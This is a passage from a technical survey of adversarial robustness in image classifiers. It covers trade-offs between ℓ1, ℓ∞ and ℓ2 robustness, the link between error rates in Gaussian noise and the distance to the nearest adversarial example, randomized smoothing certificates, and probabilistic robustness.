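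These causes can act together. Any of them can also make a model vulnerable to a single attack, so only the part of the risk that models specialized for one attack avoid counts as a conflict.

### Splitting the risk between data and model class

For Tramèr and Boneh's distribution, one can calculate how much of the risk comes from the data and how much from using a linear classifier. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ1 budget of 3, separate classifiers can keep each risk below 2.5%. Any single classifier has an average risk of at least 30.9%, so more than 28 percentage points of conflict come from the data.

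No linear classifier has a union risk below 50% at these budgets, while the combined classifier of Tramèr and Boneh has one of about 33%, so restricting the model to linear classifiers adds at least another 17 points. For a positive input, the combined classifier's score is usually 3 + X. The 3 comes from the sign of x₀, and X, a weighted sum of the weak coordinates, is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. An ℓ∞ attack lowers X by 6, so the answer stays correct if X is above 3. An ℓ1 attack turns the 3 into −3 and lowers X by at most 0.04, so the answer stays correct if X is above 3.04, which is true of almost exactly the same inputs.

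Replacing sign(x₀) with x₀ makes this classifier linear. An ℓ1 attack can then lower the score by 9, and the ℓ1 risk rises to about 84%. On unaltered inputs x₀ is either 1 or −1, so the two versions always give the same answer and have the same clean accuracy.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that the conflict does not lie in the data on standard image benchmarks. If any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. A change smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classification stays correct.

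The measured distances easily meet this condition for ℓ∞ changes. Training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart on MNIST, where the budget was 0.1, and at least 0.180 apart on a subset of ImageNet, where it was 0.005. The margin was smallest on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with a distance of 0.094 and a budget of 0.031. The SVHN and ImageNet figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

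For two perturbation sets, checking each norm separately is not enough for the argument to hold. Suppose two CIFAR-sized images from different classes differ by 0.3 in one coordinate and by 0.03 in each of the other 3,071. Their ℓ∞ distance is 0.3 and their ℓ1 distance is about 92. At the usual budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, perturbing both images in the same norm reduces their distance in that norm by at most 0.063 or 24 respectively, so a robust classifier exists for each norm. But an ℓ1 adversary can change the one coordinate of the first image by 0.3, and an ℓ∞ adversary can change the other coordinates of the second image by 0.03. This makes the two images identical, so no classifier can label both correctly.

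The argument holds with a different measure of distance, since the proof works for any metric. The size of a change can be defined as the smallest factor by which the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls must be scaled to contain it. If images from different classes are more than 2 apart on this measure, the nearest-class rule is robust to both attacks. It is also robust to every mixture of the two that the affine adversary can produce, so the condition is stricter than union risk requires.

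The published distances are for ℓ∞ only, and the ℓ2 estimates for CIFAR-10 are conclusive only at Tramèr and Boneh's smaller perturbation budgets. Rotations would need a separate check comparing each image with every allowed rotation and shift of the others.

Even when the classes are far apart, the nearest-class rule requires knowing where all possible members of each class lie. With a finite training set, one can only compare a new image with the known examples. This is nearest-neighbour classification, and the guarantee no longer applies to it. If the classes are separated, then, the data is not the cause of the conflict, but the model class, the sample or the training still could be.

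### Perfect accuracy on the training images

Tramèr and Boneh's joint CIFAR-10 networks fitted their training images perfectly, so they were large enough for the task. On new images, the better network trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 fell 39 points short of 100% union accuracy. A network that reached the ceiling set by the specialists, each trained against only one of these perturbation types, would still have fallen about 34 points short.

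Most of the failure to generalise already exists with one attack, and adding a second makes it somewhat worse. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with about 93% accuracy on attacked training images but 43.5% on attacked test images.

Either the sample or the training could cause a gap between training and test accuracy. Many networks fit the same training images, and a different procedure might find one that does better on new images. The same paper tested this with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The table shows accuracies under ℓ∞ attack for networks trained with TRADES.

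| Dataset and training | Attacked training images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, without dropout | 87.7% | 54.4% |
| SVHN, with dropout | 70.3% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, without dropout | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, with dropout | 78.8% | 52.3% |

Dropout gained 8.0 points on SVHN and 3.7 on CIFAR-10 with no extra data, so part of the original error came from training. The gap narrowed more, by 25 and 16 points, but mostly because accuracy on the training images fell. Dropout didn't help every method. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 43.5% to 43.1%.

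### What remains with unlimited data

In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study a case where the amount of data can increase without limit. The inputs are Gaussian, a hidden weight vector determines the labels, possibly with noise, and a linear classifier learns by adversarial training with a ridge penalty. Their block feature model divides the coordinates into blocks, each with its own variance, relevance to the label, attack strength and defence strength. The attack strength sets how far an adversary can move the block's coordinates at test time, and the defence strength sets how far the simulated attack moves them during training. One can therefore train against one perturbation set and test against another, although both must be ellipsoids.

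When the number of samples n and the number of coordinates d grow in a fixed ratio, the errors approach exact values. Without label noise, the clean error is

(1/π) arccos ϑ,

where ϑ is the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights, measured in a way that accounts for the variance of each coordinate. A cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 14.4%. The boundary error also depends on how far the attack can move the score compared with the score's natural spread. To find these quantities, one solves eight equations instead of fitting a classifier in d dimensions. The predictions agreed well with simulations at d = 1,000.

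If all coordinates belong to one block, the errors with and without adversarial training differ by at most a constant divided by n/d, so the difference vanishes as n/d grows. With two blocks that differ in robustness, the choice of defence matters however large the sample is. Defending the less robust block more strongly raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. Their sum falls if the attack budget is small enough, but may not fall if the budget is larger.

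If the attack acts mainly on coordinates that are irrelevant to the label, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error entirely without losing accuracy, because the classifier doesn't need those coordinates to predict the label. If the attack acts along the true weight vector, the classifier has to use the attacked direction to predict the label. Stronger adversarial training then reduces clean accuracy, and the total error is lowest at one intermediate training budget.

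By the same reasoning, two attacks on different irrelevant blocks needn't conflict, since a classifier can ignore both. If both blocks are relevant, moving weight away from one increases dependence on the other. Tanner and colleagues don't analyse two attacks at once, but the case with two relevant blocks would be the closest counterpart in their model to the choice between one strong coordinate and many weak ones.

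They also found that defending all blocks equally works well. A coordinate with little variance needs a large weight to affect the score, and large weights make the simulated attack more damaging, so uniform defence reduces the least robust weights most. However, the attack in this comparison was also uniform, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained against one type of perturbation and attacked with another.

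### Attacks that change the true label

An attack along the true weight vector can also move an input across the true boundary. The adversarial risk still counts the original label as correct, so some of the trade-off in this model comes from inputs whose label should change. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, exclude these cases by allowing only changes that leave the true score unchanged, which is slightly stricter than requiring the label to stay the same.

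A restricted attack can exploit only the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to the true ones. For ℓ2 attacks on isotropic data without label noise, a restricted attack of size ε does as much harm as an unrestricted attack of size ε√(1 − ϑ²), where ϑ is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. This equivalent size is 0.44ε when ϑ = 0.9 and 0.14ε when ϑ = 0.99. If the learned direction is exactly right, no restricted attack succeeds in any norm. In this setting, any conflict between robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes must therefore come from the sample or the training.

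Vilucchio and colleagues call these two contributions the statistical gap and the algorithmic gap. Better estimation can close the algorithmic gap. The statistical gap remains because, for the continuous weights they study, even the best possible estimator doesn't recover the true direction exactly from a finite amount of data per coordinate. Its generalisation error falls in proportion to d/n. If the true weights are sparse or take only a few discrete values, exact recovery can become possible above a critical amount of data.

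This doesn't contradict Tramèr and Boneh's theorem. In their distribution, the original label still counts as correct even when the attacked input contains no information about it, whereas here the true score is always available.

### The objective and the algorithm

The clearest sign of a training failure in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments is that the network trained on both attacks didn't learn to use the black pixels in rotated CIFAR-10 images. A detector for these pixels, combined with two networks each trained on one attack, would have an average accuracy of about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the jointly trained network. Since this combination uses no additional data, neither the data nor the sample explains the 3.8-point gap. But it contains two full networks, so part of the gap could come from the joint network's smaller size.

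We can conclude less about union risk from the same construction. The specialists were right on 71.0% of images under ℓ∞ attack and about 82.6% under rotations and shifts. The union accuracy of the combination would lie between 53.6% and 71.0%, depending on how much the specialists' errors overlap. The best joint network had 65.7%, so the combination might be better or worse.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, separates all four causes for a single ℓ2 attack. The model is a simplified transformer that learns in context: it receives labelled examples together with the input to classify, and adapts to them without changing its parameters. For two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ, the best weights under attack are

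(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ grows from zero as the budget increases. Suppose μ = (1, 0.2), the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.203, which makes τ equal to 0.1.

| Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack: (1, 20) | 1.3% | 33.9% |
| Best under attack: (0.91, 1.82) | 8.5% | 17.7% |

These weights assume full knowledge of the distribution, so a larger sample wouldn't change either row. The conflict between clean and robust accuracy lies in the data. But if a model trained for clean accuracy has 33.9% error under attack, almost half of that error comes from choosing the wrong objective.

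Kumano proves that a transformer can represent the best robust rule for every task in a family of such problems if it has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the directions that carry information about the label. Fewer layers are sometimes enough. In a simulation with ten such variances, an adversarially trained transformer with ten layers was essentially optimal, and one with two layers was nearly optimal.

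With adversarial training over T tasks and N examples per task, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T + 1/N. If there are at least two such variances, ordinary training leaves a fixed excess error even with unlimited tasks and examples. Kumano also shows that robust prediction can require more examples in the prompt. It needs a number proportional to √d to come as close to its optimum as ordinary prediction comes to its own with one example. This setting contains only one attack, so it has no trade-off between kinds of robustness. A comparable analysis of two attacks could show which of the four causes dominates.

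Even with the right objective, reaching the robust optimum can depend on the training algorithm. Kumano proves that an idealised form of gradient descent reaches it in a two-layer case where only the final attention matrix changes. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example. For ℓ2-adversarial least squares with Gaussian inputs from a single class, no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights keep getting closer to the robust minimiser, but an idealised schedule that adjusts the rate to the current weights does. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a suitable constant rate is enough.

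## What does a model's error in random noise say about its nearest adversarial example?

Measuring how often a model misclassifies an image with random noise added is easier than finding the worst perturbation of that image. If the decision boundary is flat, this error rate is enough to calculate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Ford and colleagues argue that this relationship roughly holds for trained networks, so their adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from their error rates in noise.

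### The half-space formula

Suppose a correctly classified image lies at an ℓ2 distance r from a flat boundary, and the classifier is wrong everywhere on the far side. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, whichever way the boundary faces. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds r:

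μ = Φ(−r/σ), and therefore r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative when μ is below one half, so r comes out positive.

In Ford and colleagues' example, a linear model has a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has a length of 0.1 × √3, or 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, its length is 5.54, so an adversary can change the label with a perturbation 24 times shorter than typical noise. The noise causes an error only 1% of the time because nearly all of it runs parallel to the decision boundary.

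| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Even with much stronger noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate has to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error can be more than 5 away.

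The formula gives the ℓ2 distance r, but much less information about distances in other norms. For a linear classifier with weights w, the smallest successful change is r‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞ and r‖w‖₂/‖w‖∞ in ℓ1. With r = 0.23 and a single non-zero weight, both equal 0.23. With 3,072 equal weights, they are 0.0042 (about 1/255) and 12.9. The two classifiers have the same error rate in Gaussian noise, but at the usual budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, the single-weight classifier resists only the ℓ∞ attack and the equal-weight classifier resists only the ℓ1 attack.

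### Random directions and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, start from the adversarial distance r and ask how far one has to move in a random direction to change the label. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√d perpendicular to the boundary, so one has to move about √d times as far as the adversary, or 55 times as far for CIFAR-10. This agrees with the half-space formula, which gives an error rate of Φ(−1), or 16%, for noise of typical length r√d (σ = r).

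An adversary may be limited to a random subspace of m dimensions but free to choose the worst perturbation within it. A unit vector perpendicular to the boundary has a projection of length about √(m/d) onto that subspace, so the adversary needs a perturbation of length about r√(d/m), where r is the unrestricted minimum. When m is 1% of d, this is only about ten times r.

Their theorem for flat boundaries puts the required length between

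√ζ₁ × √(d/m) × r and √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × r,

with a probability of at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ for L classes. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the chosen δ, but not on d. For δ = 0.05 and m of at least 250, they lie between 0.8 and 1.3, so the estimate is accurate to within about 15%. For a single random direction the factors √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ are 0.31 and 33. The range is so wide because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary.

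To extend the theorem to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side, and use the smaller of the balls for the two sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. It is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. If

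κr ≤ 0.2m/(ζ₂d),

the bounds still hold after multiplying the lower one by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45, with a probability of at least 1 − 4δ for two classes.

This condition is mild for large subspaces and extremely strict for small ones. On CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.05, it requires balls of radius at least 62r if the adversary controls a tenth of the dimensions. For a single random direction, the radius must be about 17 million times r. If r is 0.2, that radius is over three million, while no two images are more than 55 apart. For pure random noise at this confidence level, the theorem therefore covers little beyond practically flat boundaries.

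The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the prediction held up well in experiments. On four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues compared the length of the perturbation an attack needed with the predicted r√(d/m). In subspaces with between a hundredth and all of the dimensions, the needed length averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. They couldn't measure κ, but in two-dimensional slices the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met.

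A boundary can also curve a good deal without affecting the error rate in noise, because the effects of curvature in different directions can cancel. Let κ₁, …, κ_{d−1} be the curvatures along the directions parallel to the boundary, counted as positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away. Noise moves the image by about σ in each of these directions, which brings the boundary closer by an average of ½σ²κᵢ. To a second-order approximation, the average effect is that of a flat boundary at distance

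r − ½σ²(κ₁ + … + κ_{d−1}).

Only the sum of the curvatures matters here, so even slight curvatures have a large effect in high dimensions if they don't cancel. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, an average curvature of 0.01, that of a sphere of radius 100, shortens the effective distance by 0.15.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured these curvatures directly. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible, then measured its distance along random mixtures of those directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so at least around these images, adversarial examples don't lie in isolated pockets or on sharp spikes.

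Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, and the curvature was much smaller in random subspaces than in those found by attacks. This helps explain why treating the boundary as flat can work well for random noise even if the boundary bends in adversarial directions. In ordinary networks, though, the boundary near an image bent away from it on average. Noise then causes fewer errors than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance, so the half-space formula overestimates the distance to the nearest error. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images.

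### A theorem for noisy images

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a result about error sets of any shape. It belongs to the same family as the theorem that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible fence. For Gaussian noise, half-spaces take the place of circles: among all sets that a noisy image hits with probability μ, a half-space gains the least probability when one enlarges it by a distance ε in every direction. For any error set E,

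probability that a noisy image lies within ε of E ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The right-hand side equals one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as in the half-space formula. At least half of the noisy images therefore lie within that distance of an error, whatever the model's architecture or training method. If 1% of noisy images with σ = 0.1 are errors, at least half of all the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

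However, the inequality measures distances from the noisy images, not the clean one. The clean image can be much farther from an error or much closer to one, as two artificial classifiers show. The first makes errors only more than 5.71 away from a clean CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noise vectors are longer than that, and most of the rest end up within 0.2 of an error, even though the clean image is 5.71 away from the nearest one. The second classifier makes errors only inside a ball of radius 0.1 whose centre is 0.15 from the clean image. Noise practically never lands in the ball, but an adversary has to move the image by only 0.05. The inequality alone therefore doesn't prove that clean images have adversarial examples, and they may have them even when the error rate in noise is low.

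For the median noisy image at σ = 0.1 to be 0.5 from the nearest error, the error rate in that noise can't exceed Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. Current networks have much higher error rates. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network on noise of this strength, about 40% of the CIFAR-10 test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1%. For each of those images, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.31 of an error.

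Ford and colleagues tested how close five networks came to the bound. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. These medians were already close to the maximum the bound allows, so they could not increase much without a lower error rate in noise.

Only experiments can show whether distances from unnatural images carry over to natural ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured the distance to the region that a model labels "truck", both from natural images of other classes and from images of pure random noise. Across models the two distances were strongly correlated, and natural images were consistently slightly closer. The noise images contained no trace of a photograph, unlike the noisy copies in the theorem.

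### What trained networks do

For clean images, Ford and colleagues compared the σ at which noise causes a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For a flat boundary, the distance is 2.33σ. The measured distance was close to this value for most test images, for ordinary and noise-trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Since an attack can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones. The search also stopped at a distance of 1.

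An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the line, and its nearest errors were farther away than its error rate in noise suggested. This may be because many boundaries surround the image. If 100 flat boundaries lie at the same distance in perpendicular directions, only 0.01% of the noise has to fall beyond each one to produce a total error rate of 1%. The distance is then 3.72σ, compared with 2.33σ for a single flat boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increased the number of different classes near an image, which fits this explanation.

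Individual images can also depart from the line. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to aim for any label found an error only 0.024 away, so a low rate of one particular mistake does not indicate how far away other mistakes are.

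In Ford and colleagues' experiments, training on noise and adversarial training each increased both the tolerated σ and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Noise training increased the tolerated σ more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. On shot noise, which imitates the graininess of photographs taken in low light, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 59.3% accuracy, an adversarially trained one 82.8% and one trained on Gaussian noise 91.8%. Noise training improved adversarial robustness only moderately. Both methods also made the network less accurate on images with fog or low contrast.

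*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a larger scale, with 229 models and 13 training methods. It concludes that adversarial training brings robustness to random noise "for free". But it measures this robustness only on images that a network classifies correctly without noise, which hides adversarial training's lower clean accuracy. The table instead gives the percentage of all CIFAR-10 test images that an 18-layer network classified correctly both without noise and with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per coordinate. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

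| Training | Clean | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| On uniform noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 66.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 46.3 |

Under weak noise, the adversarially trained network is about ten percentage points less accurate than the noise-trained one. It is thirteen points more accurate when the noise is stronger than any that either network was trained on. Someone who expects only weak noise may therefore prefer noise training.

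Noise training has no effect in the last column, although Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit. They trained with much stronger noise, and the attacks may also explain part of the difference. If noise training moves the nearest error from a distance of 0.2 to 0.5, the network is measurably more robust, but an attack that moves each image by more than 0.5 can still make it fail on all of them.

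Accuracy in noise can also help expose gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences whose apparent robustness came from gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The test takes little compute, and its result doesn't depend on an attack finding errors.

However, a network can fail this test and still be genuinely robust. On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 78.2% accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The thresholds that Tramèr and Boneh found in such networks block ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but this noise pushes about one black pixel in six past them. Ford and colleagues attribute the exception to a decision boundary that is far from flat. The norm also matters, because the formula relates noise to ℓ2 distance, and Tramèr and Boneh's own ℓ∞-trained MNIST network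 had little ℓ2 robustness.

### Classifiers that seem stable

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that almost never fail under random perturbations but that an adversary can easily fool. This seems at first to contradict Ford and colleagues.

Their simplest result concerns an image at distance ε from a flat boundary and a perturbation drawn at random from a ball of radius δ. The probability that the perturbation changes the label is at most

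½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of dimensions. For fixed ε and δ, this shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Sutton and colleagues extend the result to whole datasets. Suppose each class is spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 0.2 apart and the boundary lies halfway between them. In low dimensions the balls overlap heavily and the classifier makes many mistakes. In 3,072 dimensions almost every point lies close to the plane through its ball's centre parallel to the boundary, so the classifier mislabels at most one point in ten million. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can still change the label of practically every point, while a random perturbation from a ball of that radius changes the label at most about twice in 100,000 attempts. They prove similar results for other distributions and for curved boundaries that don't bend too sharply.

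These theorems and Ford and colleagues' argument describe the same geometry, in which the error rate depends on the ratio r/σ. Sutton and colleagues hold the total length of the noise fixed as the dimension grows, so the noise in each coordinate shrinks like 1/√n and errors disappear. Ford and colleagues hold the noise per coordinate fixed, so its total length grows like √n and the error rate stays the same. They start from the observation that real networks make errors in noise. Neither argument implies that a classifier with no observed errors is safe. If 2,000 noisy copies of an image produce no error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.15%. With σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, an adversarial example could still be only 0.3 away.

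The effect requires a margin between the classes. Sutton and colleagues also analyse two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. A typical point then lies about 1/√n from the boundary, so r shrinks as fast as the noise per coordinate, and the error rate under random perturbations doesn't vanish as n grows. A small but fixed gap between the half-balls makes those errors exponentially rare, while adversarial perturbations need to be only slightly larger. Moving a boundary slightly away from the data can therefore make random testing miss a weakness that is still there.

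Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair, an attack changed the label on about 90% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these vulnerable images. The table compares the results with the bound for a flat boundary.

| Radius of the random perturbations, relative to the attack | Bound on one perturbation's chance of success | Vulnerable images on which at least one of 2,000 succeeded |
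|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

Random perturbations are much weaker than the attack, but they succeed far more often than the flat model predicts. One reason is probably that the attack searched along a single gradient direction, so the nearest error may be closer than the one it found. If it is half as far away, the perturbations in the last row are twenty times the distance to the nearest error instead of ten, and the flat model gives each about a 0.3% chance of success. With 2,000 attempts, at least one would almost certainly work. Boundaries in several directions could raise the number of successes further. On ImageNet, which has about fifty times as many dimensions, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack succeeded on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

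Sutton and colleagues also trained on noise, and they report a large loss of accuracy but no significant drop in the share of vulnerable images. Their test counts an image as vulnerable if a perturbation of any length up to 5 succeeds, so it wouldn't detect that a network's nearest errors had moved from a distance of 0.5 to 1. This makes their result easier to reconcile with the moderate improvement that Ford and colleagues found.

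### A guarantee for an averaged classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn accuracy in noise into a guarantee of adversarial robustness by replacing any base classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x.

Suppose f gives one label to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives that same label at every point within an ℓ2 distance of

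R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Moving x by δ also moves its noisy copies, which can lower the probability of the original label. Among all base classifiers that give this label with probability p around x, the probability falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the base classifier's boundary.

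If μ = 1 − p, this radius equals the distance in the half-space formula. For a linear f with two classes, f and g are the same classifier and R is the true distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, the guarantee applies to g but not to f. In the example with a small ball of errors, f makes a mistake 0.05 away from the clean image. Noise almost never lands in that ball, so the ball doesn't change the majority vote, and g has no error near the image.

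Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet with a 50-layer base network trained on noisy images. An ordinary network would be unsuitable because images with this much noise look nothing like its training data.

| Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Accuracy with the guarantee | Accuracy on clean images | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
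| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but destroys detail that the base network needs. The guarantee also takes a lot of computation because p must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image, and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ.

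Gaussian smoothing naturally protects against ℓ2 changes. If we know only p about f, we cannot certify any set larger than the ℓ2 ball of radius R. For a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about a third of 1/255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that uses other noise distributions to certify regions of different shapes, and several negative results on smoothing.

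Learning theorists use a similar approach. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm that competes with the best linear classifier even when some labels are wrong. The algorithm fits a polynomial while limiting how often small random noise changes the answer, then smooths the result so that few inputs lie near a differently labelled point. Without these steps, a large share of inputs can lie close to a polynomial classifier's boundary. Such corrections can weaken the guarantee in high dimensions. According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), another recent method guarantees a radius √d times smaller than the one it starts from, a loss that the paper's own method avoids.

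### Between the average and the worst case

Some applications can tolerate harmful perturbations if they are rare enough. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier gives the right label to an input after a random perturbation. A stricter measure, which *PRBench* also reports, sets a tolerance ρ and counts the inputs whose error rate under random perturbations is at most ρ. The smaller ρ is, the closer this measure comes to a worst-case requirement.

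Lowering the tolerated error rate in noise increases the guaranteed distance to the nearest adversarial example only slowly. With a flat boundary and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an error rate of at most ρ means a distance of at least −σΦ⁻¹(ρ), which is 2.33σ for a tolerance of 1% and 4.75σ for one in a million. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 per coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.017, so a 1% tolerance requires an ℓ2 distance of only about 0.04. In *PRBench*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network met the 1% tolerance on 89.8% of the images it classified correctly, yet AutoAttack fooled it on every image.

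Training can also target a loss between the average and the worst case. One method draws several random perturbations and minimizes the mean loss over the worst fraction of them, called the conditional value at risk. If the losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, ordinary noise training minimizes their mean, 0.65, while training on the worst half minimizes 1.15. In *PRBench*, this method reached 33.5% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but 0% under two stronger ones, so most of the apparent robustness was probably gradient masking. A hybrid method searches for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors and trains on it. It reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 44.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.8% and 46.3% for standard adversarial training, but each epoch took about five times as long.

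Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, give extreme perturbations less weight. They generate attacked images by a random process and weight each in proportion to exp(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant. If c = 1 and two attacked versions of an image have losses of 1 and 3, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

They justify this with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The bound involves a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, but written out it reduces to

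error rate in noise ≤ (mean loss in noise) / (smallest loss on any misclassified image).

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so a mean loss of 0.0069 guarantees an error rate of at most 1%. The ideal version of the method minimises the mean loss in noise, as noise training does. The attack makes harmful perturbations appear more often in the sample, and the weights correct for this. In Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's experiments, the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and adding the same weights to standard adversarial training could also improve it.

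## When does adversarial training make a model rely more on spurious features?

A classifier can also fail when a correlation in its training data stops holding. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water, a network can learn to recognise the water and then mislabel a duck standing in a forest. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, as the core features of the bird do. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks makes a model rely more on spurious features, and that training against ℓ∞ attacks does so only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones.

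### The adversarial loss

Their model predicts a number rather than a class. The input X is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the target is Y = X·θopt + W, where W is independent normal noise of standard deviation σw. The true weights θopt are non-zero only on core features, so someone who knows the core features learns nothing more about Y from the spurious ones.

A linear model with weights θ leaves a residual Y − X·θ, which is normal with mean zero and variance

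σθ² = (θ − θopt)ᵀ Σ (θ − θopt) + σw².

As in any linear regression, an ℓp attack of size ε adds ε‖θ‖q to the absolute residual, where ‖θ‖q is the dual norm (1/p + 1/q = 1). Because the residual is normal, its mean absolute value is c1σθ, where c1 = √(2/π), or about 0.80. With c2 = 1 − c1², or about 0.36, the average squared loss under attack becomes

c2σθ² + (c1σθ + ε‖θ‖q)².

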